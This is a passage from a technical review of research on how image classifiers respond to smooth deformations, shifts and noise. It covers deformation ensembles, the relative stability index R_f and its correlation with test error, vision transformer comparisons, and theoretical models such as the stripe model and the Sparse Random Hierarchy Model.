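| (1, 2) | 0.200 | 0.62 | 19.5% |
| (2, 1) | 0.200 | 0.62 | 19.5% |
| (2, 2) | 0.125 | 0.49 | 12.2% |

The sum is 1.025, so T = 2/(1,024 × 1.025), or about 0.0019. The one-pixel displacement is an average over the whole image, and the root-mean-square displacement varies from 1.4 pixels at the centre to zero at the edges.

For large c, Petrini and colleagues replace the sum with an integral and get

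δ² ≈ (π/4) n²T ln c.

In this example, the formula gives T of about 0.0011, which would produce a displacement of only 0.77 pixels. The integral is larger than the sum because it includes very low frequencies that the fixed edges rule out. Its relative error shrinks slowly as c grows, because the excess stays near 1 while the sum grows only like ln c.

The rough folding scale, (8/π³)/c², is about 0.029, which is 15 times the exact T and 25 times the approximate T. The stricter limit is about 0.013, still seven times the exact T, so folds should be very rare. At c = 3, the usable range of displacements runs from about half a pixel, where T is about 0.0005, to about 2.6 pixels, at the stricter limit.

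The range narrows as c rises. By the large-c formulas, a one-pixel displacement stays within the stricter limit only while c is below n/π, about 10 for this image size. Petrini and colleagues also report measurements on CIFAR-10 at c = 15, where many of the deformations may contain small folds.

### Other ways to draw a smooth deformation

Simard and colleagues introduced elastic distortion, the oldest of the common alternatives, in 2003 to enlarge the MNIST training set. They drew random horizontal and vertical displacements between −1 and 1 for every pixel, smoothed both fields with a Gaussian of width σ, and multiplied the result by α. Neighbouring pixels move independently when σ is very small, and the whole image shifts together when σ is very large. Training on these distortions lowered a convolutional network's test error to 0.4%, compared with 0.6% for training on simpler distortions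 such as rotation and skewing.

The distortions were meant to imitate the small oscillations of hand muscles. The most realistic distortions were apparently not the most useful for training. The best results came from σ = 4 and α = 34, although the paper's illustration presents σ = 8 as matching the hand and σ = 4 as too variable.

Thin-plate splines need fewer random numbers because only a few control points are moved at random. The rest of the image follows the displacement field that bends least while matching those points (*Revisiting consistency for semi-supervised semantic segmentation*, 2021). In *Pooling is neither necessary nor sufficient for appropriate deformation stability in CNNs*, Ruderman, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2018) used a 3 × 3 grid of control points on CIFAR-10 and moved each point by up to 2 pixels in each direction. On ImageNet they used a 5 × 5 grid and moved each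 point by up to 10 pixels. They describe these deformations as artificial but a reasonable first approximation to natural ones.

Both methods can produce folds if the displacements are large. *Domain-randomized deep learning for neuroimage analysis* (2025) describes how to avoid them by drawing a smooth velocity field and letting every point drift along it for one unit of time. Suppose the velocity at position p on a line is −2p. Moving each point by that amount in a single jump takes p to −p and reverses the order of the points. Drifting takes p to e^(−2)p, about 0.14p, which squeezes the points together but keeps their order. Paths in a fixed velocity field cannot cross, so the resulting map can always be inverted.

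A compact version divides the image into triangles and makes the velocity a linear function of position, plus a constant, within each triangle. The velocities at the corners then determine the whole field. The researchers who developed the resulting maps stated in 2015 that all of them were diffeomorphisms. *A Regularity Condition Under Which a CPAB Transformation is a Diffeomorphism* (Aflalo and Freifeld, 2026) corrects this claim. The maps are always invertible, but some are not differentiable everywhere. For example, on a line, a velocity of |p| at position p stretches everything to the right of zero by a factor of e and shrinks everything to the left by the same factor, so the map has no derivative at zero.

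Aflalo and Freifeld prove that, in two dimensions, the map and its inverse are differentiable inside the image if two conditions hold on every edge between triangles. The velocity must not be zero anywhere on the edge, except where the edge meets the image's border, and it must not run parallel to the edge along its whole length. Gaussian velocities at the corners satisfy both conditions with probability one on the usual grids, so the correction makes no practical difference to random sampling in two dimensions. Aflalo and Freifeld expect the same in three dimensions but have not proved it.

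| Ensemble | Random numbers per deformation | Protection against folds |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy, c = 3 | 8 | A low enough T |
| Elastic distortion, 29 × 29 pixels | 1,682 | Enough smoothing and a small enough α |
| Thin-plate spline, 3 × 3 control points | 18 | Small movements of the control points |
| Piecewise-affine velocity on MNIST | 50 | Drifting along the velocity field |

In *Dreaming More Data*, Hauberg, Freifeld and colleagues (2015) learned the distribution of deformations from images (last row). For each digit, they took 500 examples and found the deformations that best turned each one into similar examples of the same digit. This gave about 2,940 deformations per digit. They fitted a Gaussian distribution to the 50 velocity parameters and drew new deformations from it. For the digit 2, the main direction of variation bends the tail up or down.

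A fully connected network trained on these deformations had a test error of 0.58%, compared with 0.89% for an elaborate set of hand-designed transformations. The errors for a convolutional network were 0.44% and 0.49%, a difference within the reported uncertainty. With only 500 original images per digit, the learned deformations had a clearer advantage for both networks. The method requires images that can be aligned, which is easy for digits but much harder for photographs of dogs in different poses. Petrini and colleagues point out that their ensemble is easier to sample and needs no data.

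### Typical of which ensemble?

A deformation is typical only relative to the distribution that produced it. Maximum entropy doesn't remove this dependence, because the maximum-entropy distribution depends on which quantity we choose to hold fixed. Fixing the average bending of the displacement field (the quantity that thin-plate splines minimise) instead of its average gradient would make the variances proportional to 1/(i² + j²)². With c = 3, the broadest wave would then account for 72% of the mean squared displacement instead of 49%.

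Fixing the edges is also a choice, and it excludes all uniform shifts and rotations of the whole frame, which are among the most common changes when a camera moves. A network could therefore be very accurate under the maximum-entropy ensemble and still fail on a picture taken from slightly further left. Thin-plate splines with movable edges include such shifts, so the same network could score lower on them even at the same average displacement.

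Maximum entropy also makes the waves independent of one another and of the picture, whereas real deformations usually follow the objects in it. For example, when brain tissue shrinks with age or disease, the fluid-filled spaces around it grow, and matching structures on the left and right tend to change together. Hossain, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Anatomy-Aware Diffeomorphic Augmentation for Brain MRI*, calculated how strongly the volumes of each pair of brain regions varied together across real people, and did the same for randomly deformed copies of one brain. The real and artificial patterns were almost unrelated, with an absolute correlation below 0.09 for both elastic distortions and random velocity fields.

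Their own ensemble links neighbouring and matching regions, samples correlated changes in volume, and converts them into a velocity field in which fluid makes up for lost tissue. It reached a correlation of 0.854 without being fitted to scans of a population. Networks trained to outline brain regions from deformed copies of a single brain also did better with this ensemble, by 1.6 to 5.4 percentage points of overlap with the reference outlines. Adding generic random deformations made no significant difference on one dataset and lowered the overlap on two others.

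Hossain and colleagues did not test the maximum-entropy ensemble, but it too ignores anatomy, so there is little reason to expect it to do better. Their comparison concerns differences between people's brains, so testing how a network handles the slight distortions that a scanner introduces would need yet another ensemble. *Warp Consistency for Unsupervised Learning of Dense Correspondences* (2021), which trains networks to match points between two photographs, suggests as a rough rule that the random deformations should be about as large as the real ones. But the brain scans show that matching the size is not enough if regions that change together in reality move independently in the test.

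## How do trained networks respond to typical smooth deformations?

Accurate image classifiers respond much less to a typical smooth deformation than to random noise that changes the pixels by the same amount. Petrini and colleagues found that the two responses were about equal in untrained networks. After training, the squared response to deformations was usually 10 to 100 times smaller than the squared response to noise. Across 15 network designs, this ratio was closely related to the error rate on ordinary test images.

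### The stability hypothesis

Bruna and Mallat (2012), in *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks*, started from the observation that people write the same digit in slightly different shapes. A classifier should therefore work from a representation Φ, a list of numbers computed from the image, that changes little when the image deforms a little. They expressed this as a condition:

‖Φ(τx) − Φ(x)‖ ≤ C ‖x‖ max |∇τ|,

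where τx is the deformed image, C is a constant and max |∇τ| is the largest gradient of the displacement anywhere in the image. They did not want Φ to ignore deformations completely, because a large enough one turns a 1 into a 7.

For a uniform shift, the gradient is zero, so Φ must not change at all. Many representations can meet this part of the condition and still fail on deformations. One example is a list of the strength of each spatial frequency in the image, with no record of position. Stretching an image of 100 fine stripes by 1% leaves about 99 in the frame, so the signal moves to a different frequency and the list changes almost completely, although the picture looks the same.

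Bruna and Mallat avoided this problem with wavelets, short wave patterns that each respond to a band of frequencies. The bands are wider at high frequencies, so a 1% stretch leaves most of the signal in the same band. Their network applies wavelets, takes absolute values and averages over small areas, then repeats these steps to recover detail lost in the averaging. It learns none of its filters, yet it gave the best results of its time on handwritten digits and textures. According to Petrini and colleagues, Bruna and Mallat hypothesised that ordinary deep networks learn a similar stability and that this improves their accuracy.

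### Shifts of a single pixel

Some early measurements seemed to contradict the hypothesis. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) shifted 1,000 ImageNet images by one pixel and counted how often the predicted label changed. They used the same shift for every image and did not search for a harmful one, so this tested typical perturbations.

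The result depended on how the images were prepared. Cutting a square from the photograph and moving the square by one pixel changed the label for 5% to 14% of images in five of the tested networks. Shrinking the photograph, pasting it onto a black background and moving it by one pixel changed the label for 11% to 29%. People could not see the difference between the two versions in either case.

Shifting the input can change a convolutional network's output, even though the network applies the same filters everywhere. The cause is the aliasing described earlier, which can occur when the network reduces its resolution. One of the networks reduced its resolution by a total factor of 60 in each direction, so exact invariance is guaranteed for only one shift in 3,600.

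Training can compensate for small shifts, but apparently only on images like those in the training set. Azulay and Weiss used the internal features of a ResNet50 to compare each test image with its ten nearest neighbours in the training set. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the label of images that closely resembled their neighbours, but it changed the label of the least similar images nearly 30% of the time, even though the shifted images were cropped by the same procedure as in training.

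Newer networks are less sensitive to small shifts, but not invariant to them. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) repeated the cropping test on 1,000 ImageNet images, using both a random one-pixel shift and the most harmful one. They also used the internal representation to retrieve the most similar picture from about 1,300 images of the same class, and checked whether the shift changed the result. ConvNeXt-L is a recent convolutional network, and DINOv2 is a vision transformer trained without labels.

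| Network | Same label, random shift | Same label, worst shift | Same retrieved picture, random shift | Same retrieved picture, worst shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 94.50% | 86.45% | 75.96% | 46.33% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 97.92% | 94.35% | 86.33% | 65.58% |
| OpenCLIP | 94.44% | 85.37% | 81.98% | 57.01% |
| DINOv2 | 97.60% | 93.45% | 84.77% | 62.42% |

These results count against the strict form of the hypothesis, since Bruna and Mallat's condition allows no change under a uniform shift. The evidence is strongest for the pasted photographs, because nothing leaves the frame when they move. Petrini and colleagues' objections to earlier tests, mentioned in the previous section, apply to both the pasted and the cropped images, but they are less convincing for crops, since networks see crops throughout training.

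A weaker form of the hypothesis could still be true. A one-pixel shift can change many pixel values by a large amount, so a network might respond noticeably to it but still far less than to an arbitrary change of the same size. The shift experiments did not test this, because they did not compare shifts with arbitrary changes.

### Three measures of sensitivity

Petrini and colleagues made that comparison with the maximum-entropy deformations described in the previous section. They deform a test image x, record how far the network's output f moves, and do the same after adding random noise η to the original image. The relative stability index is

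R_f = ⟨‖f(τx) − f(x)‖²⟩ / ⟨‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖²⟩,

where the angle brackets stand for a typical value over test images and random draws. Petrini and colleagues mostly use the median, so that a few extreme images do not dominate, but means led to the same conclusions.

Two further measures separate the numerator from the denominator. Each divides by the squared difference between the outputs for two randomly chosen test images, x and z:

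D_f = ⟨‖f(τx) − f(x)‖²⟩ / ⟨‖f(x) − f(z)‖²⟩,

G_f = ⟨‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖²⟩ / ⟨‖f(x) − f(z)‖²⟩.

So R_f = D_f/G_f. Suppose the squared output change is 2 under deformations, 40 under noise and 100 between two different images. Dividing the first two numbers by the third gives D_f = 0.02 and G_f = 0.4, so R_f = 0.05. Because the measures use squares, the output moves √0.05, or about 22%, as far under a deformation as under noise.

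Dividing one output change by another removes the effect of scale. Multiplying all of a network's scores by ten makes every squared change a hundred times larger, but the network's predictions stay the same, and so do D_f, G_f and R_f.

The name "relative stability" is misleading, because a *smaller* value means a more stable network. An R_f of 1 means the network is as sensitive to deformations as to any other change of that size, and an R_f of 0.01 means it is much less sensitive to them. *How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training* (Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues, 2022) calls the same quantity "relative sensitivity", which is clearer. D_f and G_f also measure sensitivity, although the 2021 paper calls them stabilities.

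Petrini and colleagues give the noise η a length equal to the average ℓ2 distance between an image and its deformed version, because a larger change to the image usually moves the output further. For small noise, the squared output change grows with the square of the noise's length, so noise a tenth as long would make R_f a hundred times larger. Rescaling R_f afterwards would not correct a mismatch in length, since they found that this relationship breaks down for larger noise.

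The noise matches the size of the change caused by a deformation only on average. A deformation hardly alters a picture of clear sky but changes many pixels in a picture of leaves, while both pictures receive noise of the same length. R_f therefore compares typical responses over a whole test set and is not a property of each image.

### Before and after training

Petrini and colleagues measured R_f for ResNets and EfficientNets, two families of accurate convolutional networks, on MNIST, Fashion MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Before training, when the weights were random, R_f was close to 1 in every case. After training, it was generally between 0.01 and 0.1, so the output moved about a tenth to a third as far under a deformation as under noise. The deformations displaced pixels by about one pixel.

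Simpler networks did not improve in this way. In a fully connected network, where each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer, R_f began near 1 and rose during training. LeNet, a small convolutional network from 1989, reached an R_f of about 0.6 on CIFAR-10 but stayed above 1 on the other datasets tested. Training a network is therefore not enough to make it insensitive to deformations, even if it uses convolutions.

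In the more accurate networks, R_f fell gradually from layer to layer. On CIFAR-10, R_f began to fall below its initial value only when networks were trained on roughly 1,000 images or more, and it continued to fall as the training set grew.

To test whether R_f falls only because researchers routinely shift training images, Petrini and colleagues trained a ResNet18 without shifts or deformations, with random shifts of 4 pixels, and with smooth deformations. R_f fell in all three cases, and the differences were small. As expected, it was lowest after training on deformations.

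### R_f and the error rate

The main experiment compared 15 network designs on CIFAR-10, from fully connected networks and LeNet to VGGs, ResNets and EfficientNets. Petrini and colleagues trained each design five times from different random weights on all 50,000 training images and measured R_f on 500 test images. The correlation between the logarithms of R_f and the test error was 0.97. Test error predicted R_f better than either depth or the use of skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it to later layers.

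The results lay close to the line

test error ≈ 0.2 √R_f.

| R_f | Test error from the fit |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.0% |
| 0.1 | 6.3% |
| 1 | 20% |

Halving the error thus corresponds to a fourfold reduction in R_f. The formula applies only to trained networks. An untrained network also has an R_f of about 1, but it guesses among ten classes and gets about 90% wrong, not the 20% the formula gives.

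The correlation is based on only fifteen designs. If they were an independent random sample, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.91 to 0.99. However, several designs belong to the same family, so they are not independent. The set also includes both very weak and very strong networks, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain. The relationship was weaker on most other datasets. In the table, SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

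| Dataset | Correlation of error with D_f | With G_f | With R_f |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.62 | −0.85 | 0.97 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.72 | −0.68 | 0.94 |
| SVHN | 0.87 | −0.28 | 0.81 |
| MNIST | 0.71 | −0.43 | 0.75 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.69 | −0.66 | 0.74 |

R_f was the best predictor on four of the five datasets, though only slightly better than D_f on MNIST and Tiny ImageNet. D_f did better on SVHN. The Tiny ImageNet comparison covers a narrower range of designs because it leaves out the fully connected networks and LeNet, which could not learn the task. CIFAR-10 is clearly the most favourable case, and the constant 0.2 applies only to it.

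### Accurate networks are more sensitive to noise

The networks with the lowest error rates tended to have the highest G_f, so their outputs moved further under random noise, relative to the variation between images. These negative correlations between error rate and G_f are surprising because the noise is irrelevant to the label, and one would expect a good classifier to respond little to it.

The same pattern appeared when Petrini and colleagues varied the number of training images for a ResNet18 and an EfficientNetB0. On MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10, more data always raised G_f. They consider this natural, because a function that has to fit more data points becomes rougher. D_f rose or fell depending on the network and dataset.

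Much of the fall in R_f can therefore come from its denominator, G_f. For example, if additional training data raises D_f from 0.02 to 0.03 and G_f from 0.1 to 0.6, R_f falls from 0.2 to 0.05 and the fitted error from 8.9% to 4.5%, even though the network has become more sensitive to deformations in absolute terms. Somebody who saw only R_f would wrongly conclude that deformations now disturb the output less, so a report of R_f should also include D_f and G_f.

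Networks may fail to learn to ignore noise because the benchmark photographs they are trained on contain little of it. Tomasini and colleagues tested this explanation by adding noise to the CIFAR-10 training images. The error still correlated positively with D_f, and especially with R_f, and negatively with G_f. Clean training data alone therefore does not explain the pattern, at least for the small amounts of noise they added.

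### Output changes and label errors

None of the three measures counts wrong answers. Suppose a network gives a picture scores of 9 for "cat" and 2 for "dog", and a deformation changes them to 6 and 3. The squared output change is 10, but the label is still "cat". If another picture's "cat" score falls from 5.1 to 5.0 while its "dog" score rises from 5.0 to 5.1, the squared change is only 0.02, but the label switches to "dog". So a network with a low R_f can still make errors on images near a decision boundary, and a network with a high G_f can still label noisy images correctly.

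In Shifman and Weiss's retrieval test, a random one-pixel shift changed DINOv2's label for only 2.4% of images but changed the retrieved picture for 15.2%. Changes that leave the label intact therefore matter to someone building an image search on the same representation, though someone who needs only the label can ignore them.

*Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) studies vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. It measures how often small natural changes to an image alter a model's answer, and examines what changes inside the model when the answer stays the same. In Qwen3-VL-2B, at least one of the changes tested altered the answer for 37.6% of images. This figure is closer to a worst-of-k result than to the failure rate for a single random change. The changes tested also include text written over the image, which was the most disruptive, so the figure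 is weak evidence about smooth deformations alone.

The test error in the correlation is the error on *undeformed* images. Petrini and colleagues found that networks with a low R_f classify these images well. They did not report how often the networks misclassified deformed images, so R_f cannot replace random-perturbation accuracy. It cannot replace worst-case accuracy either, because it averages over random deformations, and a rare harmful one would barely change the average.

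### Do vision transformers behave the same way?

The 15 designs did not include a vision transformer. The closest large study is *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2022), which covers 410 ImageNet classifiers. These include convolutional networks, vision transformers and mixers, which process patches of an image without convolution or attention.

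Gruver and colleagues measured how fast the output begins to change as an image starts to shift, rotate or shear. Their measure is

LEE = average of ‖rate of output change‖² / number of outputs,

and it is zero if the transformation has no effect on the scores. Networks with a lower LEE under shifts were more accurate, and the trend was similar for rotation and shearing. At equal accuracy, there was no significant difference between convolutional networks and the other two types.

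This supports the stability hypothesis for transformers, but it does not replicate the R_f result. LEE is closer to D_f because it does not divide by the response to noise, and it does not correct for the scale of the outputs. Gruver and colleagues also used transformations that follow one rule across the whole image. These are still relevant to smooth deformations, because a smooth deformation approximately shifts, stretches, rotates and shears each small patch of an image.

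The transformations also differ in size. LEE describes an infinitesimal movement, whereas Petrini and colleagues used displacements of about one pixel. This difference may not matter much, since Gruver and colleagues found similar trends with two other measures that used shifts of up to 10 pixels.

*What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* (2023) also reports a correlation between ImageNet accuracy and the handling of shifts, but it measures equivariance inside the network, meaning that a layer's internal image moves along with the input. The convolutional networks it tested were more equivariant to shifts and rotations than the vision transformers. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Gruver and colleagues, who compared final outputs at equal accuracy. A transformer's later layers may remove differences still present in earlier ones.

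There is less direct evidence on smooth deformations. *Embedding Shift Dissection on CLIP* (2025) applied several standard image changes to a CLIP vision transformer and found that elastic deformation moved its representation very little. But the changes were not matched in size, so the movement could have been small because the deformation was mild.

*Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) compared the representations of original and rotated images in four recent models. Their similarity fell as the angle increased in all four, and fastest in DINOv2. But DINOv2 was the most accurate network in Shifman and Weiss's comparison, so a strong response to large rotations is compatible with high accuracy. The similarity scores are also hard to compare between models, because a model that gives all images similar representations will have high scores for rotated images too. D_f corrects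 for this by dividing by the difference between the representations of unrelated images.

None of these studies measured R_f on a vision transformer, so it is unknown whether the noise response improves accuracy predictions for these models as it does on CIFAR-10.

Networks also seem to be more sensitive to deformations of unfamiliar images, whatever their design. Gruver and colleagues found that networks trained on ordinary photographs handled shifts less consistently on medical images of tissue and retinas, and that convolutional networks and transformers lost about the same amount of consistency. This agrees with Azulay and Weiss's finding on atypical photographs. An R_f measured on images like the training data may therefore be too optimistic for a system that will see other kinds.

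### Does insensitivity cause accuracy?

A correlation across designs cannot show whether a lower R_f reduces error, because better networks differ from worse ones in many ways. One comparison in the CIFAR-10 experiment keeps the design fixed. An EfficientNetB0 pretrained on ImageNet had a much lower error and a lower R_f than one trained only on CIFAR-10. But the pretraining could have improved error and R_f separately.

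Gruver and colleagues found signs of such a common cause. Larger models, more data and better training methods reduced LEE at least as much as a design change intended to reduce aliasing. One of these training methods, which blends pairs of training images and pastes parts of one into another, improved accuracy and reduced LEE even though it has no obvious connection with shifts or rotations.

*Position* (2025) finds more generally that many quantities proposed to track test error are fragile. One of its stress tests rearranges the pixels of every MNIST image in the same random order. A fully connected network's architecture does not depend on which pixels are neighbours, so its error stays at about 3%. The error of a ResNet-50 rises from about 1.4–2.5% to 4.1–6.0%, which suggests that it gains accuracy from the spatial arrangement of pixels. The paper does not test R_f, but R_f could change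 for the fully connected network while its error stayed the same, because a smooth deformation applied *after* the rearrangement would mix unrelated pixels.

Experiments that change the sensitivity directly are more informative. Training on smooth deformations lowers R_f, but Petrini reports that it improved accuracy no more than standard data augmentation did. Azulay and Weiss trained a CIFAR-10 network that never reduces its resolution and is therefore exactly invariant to shifts. Its accuracy was about 80%, similar to an ordinary version's.

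The alias-free transformer of Michaeli and Soudry, described earlier, gives a similar result on ImageNet. In its smallest version, predictions became far more consistent under shifts, but accuracy on unshifted images rose only from 70.4% to 70.5%. The maximum-entropy ensemble excludes uniform shifts, however, so these two experiments do not show whether insensitivity to the deformations used in R_f can also improve without a real gain in accuracy.

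## Why do accuracy and insensitivity to deformations arise together?

In simple models of data, the same learning process makes a network both accurate and insensitive to irrelevant changes. This would explain why R_f and the error rate are closely related on CIFAR-10. The simplest model has a single relevant direction in input space. More realistic models also include the averaging that convolutional networks perform and the fact that objects are made of parts.

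### A label that depends on one direction

*Geometric compression of invariant manifolds in neural nets* (Paccolat, Petrini and colleagues, 2020) studies a "stripe model" in which each input is a list of d independent Gaussian numbers and only the first, x₁, affects the label. In one version, inputs with x₁ between −0.3 and about 1.19 belong to one class and all others belong to the second, so parallel planes separate the classes. A good classifier should ignore the other d − 1 numbers.

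The network has one hidden layer. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant, and replaces the result with zero if it is negative (a ReLU). Training changes each weight in proportion to an average over the training examples. For x₁, this average does not shrink toward zero as the number of examples grows, because x₁ determines the label. For an irrelevant number, positive and negative contributions would cancel fully only with infinitely many examples, and with P examples they leave a remainder of order 1/√P. All the weights grow exponentially early in training, but those on irrelevant numbers end up smaller by a factor of about √P.

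In this model, Petrini and colleagues define R_f as the squared response to noise in the irrelevant directions, divided by the squared response to equally long noise in all directions. Let w be the output's slope along a typical irrelevant direction divided by its slope along x₁. For small noise,

R_f = d w² / (1 + (d − 1) w²).

If the network is equally sensitive to all directions, w = 1 and R_f = 1. After training, w² is proportional to 1/P, so R_f also falls as 1/P once w is small. With d = 30, w = 0.1 gives an R_f of 0.23. Training on a hundred times as many examples would reduce w to 0.01 and R_f to 0.003. Petrini and colleagues trained networks on the stripe model with d = 30 and found that R_f fell as 1/P, as predicted.

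The stripe model also shows that insensitivity can reduce the error. Networks that start with large weights can fit the examples by changing each weight only slightly, so they stay about equally sensitive to all directions. Paccolat and colleagues predicted that the error falls as P^(−d/(3d−2)) for these networks and as P^(−(2d−1)/(3d−2)) for networks that start with small weights. Experiments with d = 5 and d = 10 matched these predictions. For d = 10, ten times as many examples should divide the error by about 2.3 with large initial weights and by about 4.8 with small ones. When the researchers shrank the irrelevant numbers before training, networks with large initial weights did almost as well as the others.

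Petrini and colleagues use the same model to suggest why accurate networks respond more to noise. Two training points with different labels can lie on opposite sides of a class boundary with nearly equal x₁ but very different irrelevant numbers. A network that is sensitive to all directions can change its output gradually over the long distance between them. If the network ignores the irrelevant numbers, its output has to change steeply over the short distance in x₁, and the slope is then steep along the whole boundary. Ignoring the irrelevant numbers improves accuracy but also raises G_f.

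Petrini and colleagues found that the 1/P law held for ResNets over a range of training-set sizes, but not for EfficientNets. Deformations are harder to ignore than a fixed set of input directions, because moving a dog's ear by one pixel changes different values in every photograph. Petrini found that fully connected networks can learn to ignore fixed directions but may do poorly at ignoring rotations or smooth deformations.

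### How averaging affects both sensitivities

A network can become insensitive to position by pooling, which means averaging neighbouring values. If a bright spot moves by one pixel but stays inside a 4 × 4 window, the average over the window doesn't change. A convolutional layer can learn to do this without a dedicated pooling layer, because a filter with equal weights computes a local average. The layer can also add up the outputs of several filters, such as one for a vertical edge and one for the same edge slightly rotated, so that the sum responds to both. Tomasini and colleagues call the first operation spatial pooling and the second channel pooling. Spatial pooling reduces sensitivity to local shifts, while channel pooling can also reduce sensitivity to the local stretching, rotation and shearing in a deformation.

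To separate the effects of spatial and channel pooling, Tomasini and colleagues randomly rewired the connections between the filters of successive layers in trained networks, without changing the filters. This destroys channel pooling but preserves spatial pooling. R_f still fell from layer to layer, though less than in the original networks, so both kinds of pooling must contribute. In an 11-layer VGG trained on CIFAR-10, the filters in layers 2 to 6 became smoother during training, as spatial pooling requires. The filters in layers 1, 7 and 8 did not, and the rewiring made a larger difference in those layers.

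Tomasini and colleagues then designed a task that depends mainly on spatial pooling. Each image has two bright pixels on an empty background and is labeled by whether they are closer together than a fixed threshold. The distance is never very near this threshold, so moving a pixel by one step does not change the label. As with photographs, networks with lower error on this task were less sensitive to displacement and more sensitive to noise.

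The pattern arises because repeated averaging blurs the image. Suppose the layers so far have spread each bright pixel over a width A. If the pixel moves by one step, the new blurred spot almost coincides with the old one, and the sensitivity to displacement falls as 1/A².

The ReLU sets negative noise values to zero before averaging, so they cannot cancel the positive ones, which add up. For example, the sum of 64 noise values with standard deviation σ is typically about 8σ in size, but it is about 26σ on average if the negative values are first set to zero. The squared response to noise, relative to the signal from the bright pixels, therefore grows in proportion to A.

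Doubling A thus cuts the displacement sensitivity to a quarter, doubles the noise sensitivity and cuts their ratio to an eighth. In a variant where each layer also reduces the resolution, the displacement sensitivity falls only as 1/A, so doubling A cuts the ratio to a quarter. Trained networks agreed with these predictions for most of their layers. To get this agreement in the version without reduced resolution, however, Tomasini and colleagues had to remove the negative values from the noise before adding it. With ordinary noise, the 12-layer network did not follow the predicted trend, so the theory may be accurate only for very deep networks.

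Pooling explains how a network can become both less sensitive to deformations and more sensitive to noise. It explains accuracy less well, because recognising a dog also requires detecting its parts, whereas comparing the distance between two pixels requires little more than pooling. Tomasini and colleagues suspected that discarding the position of features helps more when a network has extracted the right features. They called for synthetic data in which features combine into larger ones.

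### Images made from random rules

*How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data* (Tomasini and Wyart, 2024) introduced such data with the Sparse Random Hierarchy Model. The model generates an image by expanding a class label into features, each of those into smaller features, and so on for L levels. Every symbol (a label or feature) has m alternative expansions, called synonyms, each consisting of s features in a fixed order. Different symbols never share an expansion. The expansion rules are drawn at random once and used for every image.

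The model also adds empty positions. Each feature has its own cell of s₀ + 1 positions and occupies one of them at random, leaving the other s₀ empty. At the next level, an empty position expands into empty positions only.

Here is a small example with two classes, L = 2, s = 2, m = 2 and s₀ = 1.

| Symbol | First expansion | Second expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | A B | C A |
| Class 2 | B B | A C |
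| A | a b | c a |
| B | b c | a a |
| C | c b | a c |

To generate an image of class 1, choose the expansion A B. Each feature has a cell of two positions. If A lands in the second position of its cell and B in the first of its own, the result is 0 A B 0, where 0 marks an empty position. Each of these four positions now expands into four. Choose a b for A and place it as a00b, then choose b c for B and place it as 0bc0. The two empty positions become 0000 each, which gives a one-dimensional image of 16 positions:

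0000 a00b 0bc0 0000

The table shows what happens to the label when parts of this image change.

| Change | Image | Class |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0000 a00b 0bc0 0000 | 1 |
| Synonym: a b becomes c a | 0000 c00a 0bc0 0000 | 1 |
| The letter a moves by one position | 0000 0a0b 0bc0 0000 | 1 |
| All of A moves by one position at the upper level | a00b 0000 0bc0 0000 | 1 |
| The first b becomes a | 0000 a00a 0bc0 0000 | 2 |

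In the last row, the pair a b has become a a, which is an expansion of B. The upper level is now B B, which belongs to class 2. So changing one letter can change the class, but moving a letter within its cell never does. The rules generate 512 different images of each class: 8 choices of expansions multiplied by 64 choices of positions.

These movements are harmless because some positions are empty. If every position held a feature, a letter could move only by replacing or swapping with another, which could change the class. With space around them, letters can move while keeping their identities and order. Tomasini and Wyart compare this to a line drawing of a dog, which still shows a dog if the distances between the lines change a little.

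The small movements in the model are a discrete version of smooth deformations. However, each letter moves within its own cell independently of its neighbours, whereas a smooth deformation moves neighbouring points by similar amounts. Tomasini and Wyart also tried a version without separate cells, in which the features can take any positions in their patch as long as their order stays the same. The networks needed a similar number of examples to learn this version.

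### The number of examples needed

Tomasini and Wyart trained networks on increasing numbers of examples and recorded when the test error fell to 10%. They compared convolutional networks with locally connected networks, which have the same layout but learn separate weights for each position. With n_c classes, and leaving out constants, the numbers of examples followed these laws:

| Network | Examples needed | For L = 3, s₀ = 1, n_c = m = 10 |
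|---|---|---|
| Locally connected | (s₀ + 1)^L · n_c · m^L | 80,000 |
| Convolutional | (s₀ + 1)² · n_c · m^L | 40,000 |

The constants differ between the two kinds of network, so the table doesn't mean that a convolutional network needs exactly half as many examples. How the requirement grows with the number of levels matters more. When s₀ = 1, empty positions multiply it by 2^L for the locally connected network but only by 4 for the convolutional one, so at L = 6 the factors would be 64 and 4. At L = 2 the factors are equal, and the main experiments used only L = 2 and L = 3, so the evidence for the difference covers a narrow range.

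Both numbers are small compared with the number of possible images. For s = 2, the rules in the table's last column generate about 1.6 trillion images, and a network needs tens of thousands of training images to learn to classify them.

The factor for locally connected networks arises because a weight attached to one input position receives a feature in only a fraction 1/(s₀ + 1)^L of the images, or one in eight for L = 3 and s₀ = 1. The other seven don't help train the weight because the position is empty, so the network needs eight times as many examples as it would without empty positions. Convolutional networks use the same weights at many positions, so a feature can contribute to learning wherever it appears. Tomasini and Wyart could not explain why the factor for convolutional networks is the square of s₀ + 1.

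### Learning synonyms and displacements at the same time

Tomasini and Wyart measured sensitivity to displacements much as D_f does, but inside the network. To measure sensitivity to synonyms, they replaced groups of features with random synonyms instead of moving them. Both sensitivities dropped at about the same training-set size as the test error in locally connected, convolutional and fully connected networks, and in common designs such as VGG, ResNet and EfficientNet.

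The claim that the sizes are equal is slightly weaker than it sounds, because the researchers chose the thresholds for "low" sensitivity after looking at the curves and used different thresholds in different experiments. The more important result is that the three training-set sizes rise and fall together as the data become harder or easier.

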